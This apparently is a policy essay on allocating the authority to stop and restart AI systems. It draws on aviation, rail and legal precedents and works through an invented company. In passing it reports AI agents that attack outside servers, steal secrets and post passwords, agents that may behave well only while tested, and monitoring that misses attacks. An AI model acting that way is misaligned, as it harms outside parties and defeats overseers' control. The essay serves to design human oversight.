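A trigger holder should use the smallest measure that will end the danger. This rule makes it harder to pass off a punishment as a precaution, because an order much wider than the danger needs some other explanation. The law behind the designation that Lin blocked contains a version of this rule, requiring the Secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth's letter repeated those words, but nothing in the record shows which measures he had considered. A better rule would require the trigger holder to name the next smaller measure and explain why it would fail.

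Courts can also require shutdown orders to be narrow, though the company that sues may gain little. In Hornbeck v. Salazar, a company whose ships supplied drilling rigs challenged the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order on 22 June, less than four weeks after Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued it. The department had treated every rig as equally dangerous and had not explained why the ban began at 500 feet of water. The report behind the order had also implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, which several of them denied.

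Salazar issued a new suspension on 12 July. It covered almost the same rigs, though he defined it by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth and defended it at much greater length. He lifted it in October, about seven weeks early. The appeals court cleared the department of contempt, reasoning that Feldman had forbidden it to enforce the first order but not to issue another. The lawsuit therefore led the department to justify the suspension better, but it allowed hardly any drilling to resume.

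An official who wanted to keep a company's model offline could replace each cancelled order with a new one. Whoever cancels a stop should therefore say what new evidence would justify another. Narrowing a stop requires knowledge that nobody has in the first hour of an AI incident. It seems fair to allow a broad first stop when the source of the problem is unclear, and to require that it be narrowed before anyone extends it.

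Written reasons are most useful when the trigger holder records them at the time of the decision. Michael dated his memo 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, so it cannot have been the basis for those announcements. During an emergency, the trigger holder need only write one sentence saying what the system did and what is being stopped. The full explanation can follow within the hour.

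### Expiry and separation of roles

The Roman Republic set a time limit on emergency power and separated the person who granted it from the person who held it. In a crisis, one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, appointed a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. By custom he did not appoint himself. The dictator had to step down when he had finished his task, or after six months at the latest. Cincinnatus, according to tradition, resigned after about two weeks in 458 BC. The limits held for some three centuries. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar later took it for life. Both commanded armies, and nobody could force them to leave.

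Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a modern version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004):

1. The executive may act alone for a week or two, until the legislature can vote.
2. A simple majority may extend the emergency for about two months.
3. The next extension of two months needs 60% of the votes, and the one after that 70%.
4. Every later extension needs 80%.

At the last stage, 21 members of a 100-member legislature can end the emergency by refusing to extend it. A seven-member commission like the one proposed for California would need four votes for the first extension and six at the last stage, when any two members could end the shutdown.

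Ackerman's rising majorities suit wars and terrorist attacks, where the danger tends to fade while officials get used to their powers. A dangerous model does not become safer by sitting idle for six months, and two commissioners under commercial pressure could release it. His scheme therefore needs a change for AI. When an extension fails, the emergency order should lapse, but the system should stay off until whoever holds restart authority decides under the ordinary rules whether to restart it. A temporary stop by a single employee should still end automatically, because that is the main protection against an employee acting on a grievance.

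The Defense Department did not adequately separate negotiating with a company from judging whether it was a threat. Michael had been a principal negotiator with Anthropic for months when he wrote the memo that declared it a threat. The department's own regulations require a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Nobody at an AI company should be able to order an emergency stop against a rival team's project or a customer they are negotiating with. Security staff can cut off a customer whose agents are attacking someone, but sales staff should have no access to that control.

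### Checking who gave the order

A shutdown command is itself a target for attackers. Companies can authenticate it with the same methods they use to protect payments:

1. The trigger holder writes an order that specifies the system, the measure and the time at which it lapses.
2. A small hardware key signs the order with a secret code that never leaves the device.
3. The machine that carries out stops checks the signature against a list of current trigger holders.
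4. It rejects any order that is more than a few minutes old or that it has seen before, so nobody can record a genuine order and send it again.
5. It carries out the order and notifies every other trigger holder.

With this arrangement, a stolen password is not enough to order a shutdown. But a signature proves only whose key signed the order, not who used the key or why, which is why everyone else is notified. As with a permit server, the agents must not be able to access the keys or the program that checks signatures. Someone on site should still be able to disconnect the machines by hand if the keys or the program fail.

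Orders from a government need checking as well. Officials gave Anthropic its first deadline on 12 June by phone, and an impostor could make a similar call. A company can agree on contact numbers with the relevant agencies in advance and call back before it acts.

### Review, logs and penalties

Anyone harmed by a shutdown needs to be able to appeal to someone independent while it is still in force. In Anthropic's case, the courts acted quickly at first, granting an injunction 17 days after the company sued on 9 March, though the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, as Breaking Defense reported in *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). The Washington court refused in April to suspend the other designation and did not rule on it until 200 days after Anthropic had sued. The Pentagon was due to finish removing Claude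 five days later.

Anthropic told Lin that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled within days of the announcements. A review that takes months cannot undo that kind of damage. A company could have someone outside the trigger holder's chain of command review a stop within hours. The AI Kill Switch Act allows five days for reconsidering a government order, which is closer to what a company needs, but the same Secretary who gave the order would reconsider it.

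Logs should record every refused request for a stop, as well as every stop that took place. Otherwise, an executive could block a justified stop without leaving a record for reviewers. A copy of the logs should go to a system that neither the people who can trigger a shutdown nor the AI agents can alter.

Perez lists responsibility for a wrongful stop among the questions the law has not settled. Penalizing every false stop would frighten the people a company most needs to act, so penalties should apply only to bad faith. A usable test from retaliation law is whether the person would have ordered the stop without the grudge, rivalry or contract dispute. The same test works for someone who refused to order a stop. Penalties may deter employees and executives, who have jobs to lose, but probably not a thief in another country. Officials may also have little to fear. Lin cancelled the designation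 and forbade the government to enforce it, but Hegseth faced no personal penalty.

### Whether safeguards bring back paralysis

Eight safeguards could cause the kind of delay that leads to missed stops. An engineer who must justify an order, sign it and expect an inquiry may decide to wait for a manager. The usual reply is that most safeguards can operate after the stop. The delays in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared in advance.

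| Safeguard | Misuse it mainly prevents | Delay before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest effective measure | Punishing a company or disabling a rival | About a minute |
| Written reasons | Inventing a justification later | Under a minute for one sentence |
| Automatic expiry | Keeping a system off after the emergency has passed | None |
| Prompt review | Abuse by officials and executives | None, if the stop stays in force |
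| Separation of roles | Declaring an emergency for one's own gain | None |
| Authenticated commands | Stolen credentials and impostors | Seconds, or a few minutes to call back |
| Logs | Secret stops and blocked stops | None |
| Penalties | Bad faith by employees and executives | None directly, though fear may cause hesitation |

Paperwork would delay an internal shutdown order by two or three minutes. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping their test runs in July, and paperwork was not the cause. The added delay is therefore acceptable for a test run.

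The case for letting one person order a short shutdown is weaker where even a short stop does lasting harm. A supplier that disables a military model for ten minutes during an operation, or an executive who takes a competitor offline on the day of its product launch, does the damage before anyone can review the decision. For systems like these, even a short full halt should need a second person's agreement.

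Reviewing shutdowns afterwards also does nothing when someone blocks a shutdown, because there is no shutdown to review. The only remedy that works in time is a second holder of the shutdown power whom the person blocking the shutdown cannot overrule or dismiss.

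## Who may restart a system, and on what evidence

The authority to let a halted system run again should not belong to the person who ordered the stop or to anyone who loses money while the system is off.

The decisions to stop and to restart a system suit different people. A stop may have to happen within minutes, so whoever is on duty should be able to order it. A restart can usually wait for people who know more, and a mistaken restart brings back the danger. Whoever loses money from the halt will press for an early restart. The person who ordered the stop isn't neutral either, because keeping the system off makes the order look justified.

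OpenAI restarted too early in July 2026. It resumed its security evaluations after blocking only the weaknesses it knew about, and within days its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides the best-documented example of a restart decision. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let other 737 MAXs keep flying. On 7 November it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser on the tail moved by itself, as an interim measure while the investigation continued (FAA, 2020). On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

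China grounded its fleet the next day, and many other countries followed on 12 March with little evidence. Ireland's regulator stopped flights because it lacked "sufficient information from the flight data recorder" (IAA, 2019). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, called its suspension a "precautionary measure". On 13 March Canada joined some 40 countries that had already acted. It cited satellite data that showed possible but unproven similarities between the crashes. The United States followed hours later, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

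The FAA had waited for better data. It received more detailed tracking data on 11 March and analysed it until the early hours of the 13th. Wreckage then showed that the aircraft's settings would have armed MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. The tracking data and the wreckage together suggested that the two crashes had a common cause.

Some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation, but officials decided against it, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* describes the same government review differently, saying it found that the agency wanted more detailed data and had not overridden its staff. US airlines kept flying the aircraft for three days after the second crash. It makes sense to wait for firm evidence before a restart,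 but waiting for it before a shutdown leaves passengers exposed to the danger.

### What the 737 MAX needed to fly again

The FAA's 2019 grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, had no end date and applied until the agency decided that the ban was "no longer necessary to address an emergency". Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, so Boeing could gather the evidence it needed to return the aircraft to service.

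In the days after the grounding, EASA set four conditions for lifting it, none of which set a date, according to Wings Magazine. Investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to complete its own wider review of the design, and crews had to be adequately trained.

The FAA identified seven safety issues. Most concerned MCAS, which relied on a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The table pairs each remedy with a possible AI equivalent.

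| Fault in the 737 MAX | Remedy | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Check the agent's logs against a separate source |
| MCAS could push the nose down again after each correction by the pilots | One activation per event | Stop a blocked agent from simply trying again |
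| Repeated commands could exceed what the pilots could counter | A limit that leaves the pilots enough control | Cap permissions so that agents cannot take over their own machines |
| Crews could not manage the failure and its many effects | Software changes, new procedures and training, so that safety does not depend on a quick response | Add an automatic cut-off in case the engineer on call is slow |
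| A warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft | Monitor every run |
| A rare computer fault required pilots to act in time | A monitor that detects and shuts down wrong commands | Block forbidden requests outside the model |
| A repair shop missed a badly calibrated sensor | An independent check after repair, and a sensor test on every aircraft | Test the exact version that will restart |

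Boeing and the FAA found the computer fault by reviewing the whole system rather than by investigating the crashes. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes another hidden danger, that a failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without a command. An AI developer that closes only the route its agents used will miss faults like these.

The remedies made a sensor failure survivable and did not depend on preventing every failure. This is a useful standard for AI, because nobody can yet prove that a retrained model will never attempt to escape. A developer can instead assume that the model will try, and show that the sandbox would contain it.

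### Proof of repair instead of a date

In July 2019 Boeing began predicting that the 737 Max would be approved to fly again by the end of the year, to support its financial projections, according to Aviation Week's *FAA To Boeing*. On 12 December the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, met Boeing's chief executive to discuss the company's schedule, which the agency called unrealistic. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief as American pushes off return* (2019) quotes the agency's concern about a perception that Boeing's statements were "designed to force FAA into taking quicker action". Dickson said the agency's requirements had to be "100% complete" before approval, according to Alabama Public Radio's *FAA Chief Pushes Back On Boeing Pressure To Return 737 Max Jets* (2019). In June 2020 he told the Senate that the process was "not guided by a calendar or schedule" (FAA (2020)).

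The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows how much work remained at the end of 2019, when Boeing hoped to return the aircraft to service. The FAA began its software audit and flew the certification test in June 2020, and it finished testing the response to computer failures in August. Returning the aircraft in 2019 would have put passengers on board before any of these checks. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months.

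The FAA approved all the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating any approvals to Boeing. It also had the changes reviewed by a board of experts who had taken no part in the original certification. EASA assessed the 737 MAX separately, which took about 20 experts some 20 months (EASA, 2020), and allowed it back into service in January 2021.

Even so, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing for evidence. It analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests but carried out only about 50 hours itself. People reviewing an AI system would depend on its developer in the same way unless they could run the model themselves.

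The FAA both imposed and lifted the ban, so the episode better supports keeping restart authority away from the company that is losing money than giving the powers to stop and restart to different bodies. When an AI company halts its own system, no regulator automatically takes over the restart decision, so the company has to separate that authority from financial interests among its own staff.

A halt can be short even when restarting requires proof. In January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 737 MAX 9 aircraft after a panel blew out of one in flight. On 24 January it approved an inspection and maintenance process that each aircraft had to complete before returning to service (FAA (2024)). The grounding lasted about three weeks because mechanics could check for the fault directly.

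### Keeping a stopped system safe

A stopped system can still cause harm. The oil train that rolled into Lac-Mégantic in 2013 had been parked on a slope with nobody aboard, and its air brakes lost pressure after firefighters shut down the last running engine.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes several missed chances to prevent the derailment. The engineer set seven hand brakes, although the railway required at least nine and the train needed between 17 and 26. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so he could not tell that the hand brakes alone would not hold the train. After a fire, the railway sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a controller and left. The train started to roll about 59 minutes after the engine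 stopped. A second set of air brakes should have engaged when the pressure dropped, but the air leaked too slowly to trigger them.

An AI company could repeat the engineer's mistake by treating a lack of suspicious traffic while its models are off as evidence that a new network block works. It has to test the block with a model that is trying to get past it. The company should also find out what the halted system was keeping safe, for example whether its agents were monitoring other agents. Someone who understands the system should remain responsible for it until it restarts.

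The fire on the train resulted from a bad restart. The locomotive's engine had failed eight months earlier, and the railway, under pressure to return it to service without a long and costly repair, fixed it with an epoxy-like material that was too weak. The material failed, and oil collected in the turbocharger, overheated and caught fire.

### A restart procedure for an AI system

The return of Anthropic's models in June and July 2026 was what Perez calls "a structured reopening", which he finds that AI rules largely neglect. A company could write its own procedure:

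1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone rebuilds or deletes anything, staff copy the model's weights, the agents' instructions and the logs to storage that neither the agents nor the responsible team can alter.
2. Account for actions already under way. Staff list what the agents have sent, bought, changed or scheduled, cancel what they can and warn anyone affected. They also close any accounts the agents created and replace every password they could have read.
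3. Find the cause, if possible by reproducing the incident in a sealed environment.
4. Fix it, and look for other routes to the same harm.
5. Have someone outside the responsible team test the fix. The tester repeats the incident, tries variations and has the right to fail the repair.
6. Restart in stages, with few agents and limited tools at first.
7. State in writing what would trigger another stop, and who is watching for it.

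If investigators do not find the cause, the system could return only with restrictions that prevent the harm whatever the cause, such as no internet access. EASA did something similar with the 737 MAX. It let the aircraft return to service but prohibited certain approaches that demand very precise navigation, because tests did not fully support using the aircraft for them.

The tester also needs enough trials. Suppose an agent escaped in one run out of every 100 before the repair. If the repair did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no escapes in 100 test runs. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5%. This assumes the runs are independent and the agent behaves the same in a test as in normal use. An agent that recognises the test may behave well until it is over, so the later stages need close monitoring too.

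EASA required a flight without passengers before the aircraft resumed commercial service, and it kept monitoring the aircraft afterwards. An AI company could start with an internal copy, then serve 1% of its customers, then 10%. Each stage has to last long enough for the fault to reappear. OpenAI's agents took up to a day to find their new route in July, so a one-hour stage would probably have revealed nothing.

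Restarting a system should require approval from two people, because a system that stays off is usually safe. One approver should be a technical expert from outside the responsible team who has seen the test results. The other should hold restart authority and have no bonus or sales target that depends on the system. As with any two-person rule, at least three people should qualify. The same two approvals should be required before the system moves from limited to full service, and before anyone runs the preserved weights for an investigation. Stopping the system again at any stage should take only one person.

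### Reconciling a stop that expires with a restart that needs proof

Investigators may need weeks to find a fault, so if every stop ended after a fixed time, a dangerous system could restart before anyone had repaired it. If every stop instead lasted until somebody proved the system safe, one employee with a grievance could keep a service offline for weeks.

One option is to decide the first stop and the later shutdown separately. The first stop is temporary and lapses unless a senior holder of shutdown authority confirms it. Once confirmed, the shutdown ends only if evidence supports restarting the system.

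| | Temporary stop | Confirmed shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One authorised person | A senior holder |
| Evidence needed | A written trigger condition, or a reasonable suspicion | A credible danger that needs investigation |
| What ends it | The time limit, or an earlier decision to resume | Proof that the alarm was false or that the repair works |
| If nobody acts | The system resumes | The system stays off |
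| Main risk | A dangerous system restarts | A safe system stays off too long |

The senior person whose acknowledgement starts the time limit should be able to confirm the shutdown without proof of danger. The FAA, for example, grounded the 737 MAX because "some similarities" between the crashes called for further investigation. If the senior person lets the shutdown lapse, the employee who ordered it should need new evidence to order another.

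A confirmed shutdown may keep a system off for too long, especially if nothing was wrong. A company cannot prove that it has repaired a fault that never existed, so proof that the alarm was false must also be enough for a restart. For example, if the outside address that an agent contacted turns out to belong to an approved test server, the two approvers could clear the system within hours, without the full procedure.

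The senior holder should write down the conditions for a restart within a day or two of confirming the shutdown, and change them only if new evidence emerges. Reviewers should have deadlines, and the system should stay off if they miss them. For example, if a tester does not assess a repair within five days, the job should pass to another tester. The team that runs the system should be able to appeal to someone independent if it thinks the conditions are impossible to meet. Airlines and others affected by the FAA's order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. While the system is off, the company can move customers to an older model, which reduces the pressure to restart it before the evidence is ready.

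## A worked allocation of authority for one company

Larkfield is an invented company that runs a frontier model for ten million users and several thousand agents for internal research and testing. The table shows one way it could divide the authority to stop the model and the agents. The time limits are estimates that the company would correct after a few drills.

An engineer and a deputy are awake and at work on every shift. The board committee has five members. The "restart pair" in the table are the two people who must approve a restart: a tester from another team and a manager with no financial stake in the system. Larkfield has a backup for each.

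| Holder | What they may stop | For how long | Whose confirmation, and by when | Who stands in | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Any internal run; one customer's agents; up to 5% of public traffic | 4 hours from the safety officer's acknowledgement | Nobody's to begin; the safety officer's within the 4 hours, or the stop lapses | The deputy, after 5 minutes | The safety officer, if the stop has not yet lapsed |
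| Safety officer | Any internal run; part of the public service; the whole public model jointly | Until the restart pair approves | For the whole public model, the chief executive or committee chair beforehand, and the committee within 72 hours | A deputy safety officer, after 15 minutes | The restart pair |
| Chief executive | Any internal run; the whole public model jointly | Until the restart pair approves | For the whole public model, the safety officer or committee chair beforehand, and the committee within 72 hours | A named executive, after 15 minutes | The restart pair |
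| Board committee | Anything | Until the restart pair approves | Three of its five members, within 12 hours of a request | The vice-chair for the chair, after 30 minutes | The restart pair; the committee may revise the conditions but not waive the test |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing, but a warning counts as a severe alert | Does not apply | The on-call engineer must answer within 15 minutes | A colleague | The restart pair; the evaluator may test the repair |
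| Regulator | Whatever the law allows | As long as a written order lasts, or 72 hours for an unwritten one | A company lawyer calls the agency back within 15 minutes | The agency's duty officer | The restart pair, once the order has ended |

Some rules apply to every row. Whoever answers a severe alert must stop the run unless they can show within 15 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to do this and then expects them to pause the activity. Whoever gives an order must sign it with a hardware key, and all the other holders hear of it at once. Nobody may halt the monitoring alone. A stop stays in force during an appeal. The company needs the committee's approval to dismiss anyone who ordered, confirmed or refused to lift a stop.

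The engineer's narrow stops are technically feasible. The software firm MuleSoft sells a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Larkfield would have to write its own trigger conditions, since RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear industry thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

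### Agents on outside systems at 3 a.m. on a Saturday

At 3:00 an alert reports that a test agent has logged in to another company's server. The on-call engineer is dealing with an outage and misses the page. At 3:05 the deputy gains the authority to act. By 3:07 the deputy has checked the connection in a network log that the agents cannot reach and ordered the run stopped. A tool like the one in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision, would cut the agents off before 3:08.

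The safety officer wakes and acknowledges the stop at 3:45, so it will lapse at 7:45 unless somebody confirms it. The officer confirms it at 5:30, before knowing the cause. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that staff spend the first six hours preserving evidence before they interpret it. Larkfield's officer has to decide sooner, so confirming a stop requires only a credible danger.

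The stand-in rule resolves this case, but the response would have been fast enough for only part of the July attack. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If its responders then used their full 30 minutes, the pause would come an hour after detection. That would have been soon enough on 19 July, when OpenAI's agents stole the stored secrets two hours and forty minutes after the alert. On 11 July, the agents took only 29 minutes from uploading a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face to posting working passwords on their message board. Even if the upload had been detected immediately, agents that fast would have finished about half an hour before the pause.

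Much of the remaining harm therefore depends on when the alert arrives, and it may not arrive at all. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them in all ten. The authority allocated in the table can't stop an attack that nobody notices, recover stolen passwords, or halt a copy of an agent already running on someone else's machine. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for containing such systems, finds very little work on what to do once one is outside human control.

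### A chief executive who wants a stop lifted

On Thursday the safety officer stopped a group of agents that were preparing Larkfield's next product, because one had used a password nobody had given it. At 9:00 on Monday, with the launch due on Wednesday, the chief executive orders the officer to lift the stop.

The officer cannot carry out the order, because only the restart pair can let the agents run again. By 9:10 the officer has logged the order and the refusal, and the committee chair has a copy. The chief executive appeals at 9:30, so the committee must answer by 21:30. It may replace a condition that the team cannot meet, but it can't skip the test of the repair.

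A false alarm may cause Larkfield to miss its launch unnecessarily. If the alarm was real, the chief executive might get around the stop, for instance by telling another team to start the same agents under a new name, so the officer's order has to cover every copy. The chief executive may also pressure the restart pair, who are employees too. Protection from dismissal only partly shields them, because the chief executive also controls their promotions.

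An engineer's temporary stop has weaker protection under the table. The safety officer can lift it alone, so a chief executive who phones the officer at 4:00 on Saturday morning might get it lifted. The committee would then see the call in the log only after the agents were running again.

### A government order with a 90-minute deadline

At 13:00 on a Friday, a caller who says he works for a federal agency tells Larkfield to withdraw its public model by 14:30. He mentions national security but cites no law. A company lawyer calls the agency on a number the two sides agreed on last year and confirms by 13:12 that the demand is genuine. The company's lawyers doubt that it is lawful.

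They can settle that after 14:30, because Larkfield's policy is to obey a verified demand first and contest it afterwards, unless the halt itself would put lives at risk. The chief executive still wants to refuse, but any two of the three can stop the whole model, and the safety officer and the committee chair agree to the withdrawal at 13:50. Staff move hospitals to an older model and switch off the new one at 14:20.

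If the agency has put nothing in writing when the 72-hour limit expires on Monday afternoon, the restart pair may bring the model back. If it has sent a formal order, Larkfield obeys the order and challenges it in court.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the June order would not have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That is one side's account, and Anthropic thought there was little to fix. Even so, three days offline is tolerable when a company cannot yet tell whether the danger is real.

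Ten million people may lose the service for a weekend because an official was mistaken or held a grudge. Larkfield should refuse a second unwritten demand unless it comes with new evidence, or one official could keep the model offline three days at a time. The lawsuit is the only protection in the table against a formal order with no end date.

### A shutdown command from a thief

Someone using the on-call engineer's password orders a full shutdown of the public model. The machine that executes shutdown orders rejects this one within seconds because it isn't signed with the engineer's hardware key.

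Suppose the thief has stolen the key as well. The machine still rejects the order, because the engineer may stop only 5% of public traffic. The thief then stops that 5%, and all the other holders receive a notice. The real engineer reports the theft at 14:05, security staff cancel the key, and the safety officer lifts the stop at 14:20. About 500,000 people lose the service for 20 minutes. The 5% limit protects the service more than the signature check does here, because the thief's order carries a genuine signature.

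Marlin, a critic of the AI Kill Switch Act quoted in Computer Weekly, calls a shutdown button at every major AI company "a prize for anyone who wants to steal it". An attacker may not need to steal the button, because OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. Larkfield should use that default only for its internal runs. If the default also covered its ten million users, anyone who could crash the tool could take them all offline without ordering a shutdown.

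### Changing one entry at a time

If the first stop needed two people, the thief with one key could not trigger it. But on Saturday morning, the deputy is ready to stop the agents at 3:07 and the safety officer does not answer until 3:45. Waiting for the second signature would let the agents run for another 38 minutes, longer than the 29 minutes OpenAI's agents needed to obtain working passwords.

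Removing the deputy is worse. The agents then run until the engineer has finished with the outage, which could easily take until 4:30.

Automatically halting internal runs when a severe alert goes unresolved for 15 minutes would limit both failures. OpenAI wrote to two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown, but for now the process relies on people, according to The Next Web (2026). Larkfield's table also relies on people, and the company should add the automatic halt as soon as it has one that works.

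Other changes to the allocation would lead to worse outcomes in the other cases. If the engineer could stop the whole public model, someone using the stolen key would cut off ten million people instead of 500,000. If the chief executive held restart authority, the agents with the stolen password would be running again by Monday morning. Without the 72-hour limit on unwritten orders, an order given by phone could keep the public model offline for months, and a court would have no document to review.

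Deleting the outside evaluator's row changes none of the four outcomes.

### Whether the evaluator should be able to stop anything

Some designers would let the outside evaluator halt internal runs, and they have a good case, because under the table's allocation the evaluator must rely on publicity, which the company may partly control. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers can't judge a warning properly without the evidence behind it.

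The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of letting an evaluator order stops as well. Over 10,000 alerts, an engineer deciding alone would miss 20 emergencies and order 198 false stops. Adding an evaluator who judges independently would cut missed emergencies to 4 and raise false stops to about 392. That is about 12 extra false stops for each additional emergency caught, which is a reasonable trade for test runs, where a false stop loses a few hours' work.

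But the evaluator would need at least five people to keep watch around the clock. In a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, that would leave almost no time to evaluate anything. The power to halt runs could also compromise the evaluator's independence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among the things a good evaluator needs. An evaluator who had halted a run could hardly give an impartial account of whether the halt was justified, so Larkfield would need a different outsider to review those halts.

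Larkfield's evaluator stays impartial if it cannot trigger a shutdown, but the company must then rely on its own employees to act on a warning. Giving the evaluator that power would require Larkfield to pay for a second night shift and accept twice as many interrupted tests. The table doesn't give the evaluator this power because Larkfield's engineers must already answer every warning within 15 minutes. If they had dismissed even one warning that proved correct, Larkfield should give the evaluator the power and pay for the night shift.
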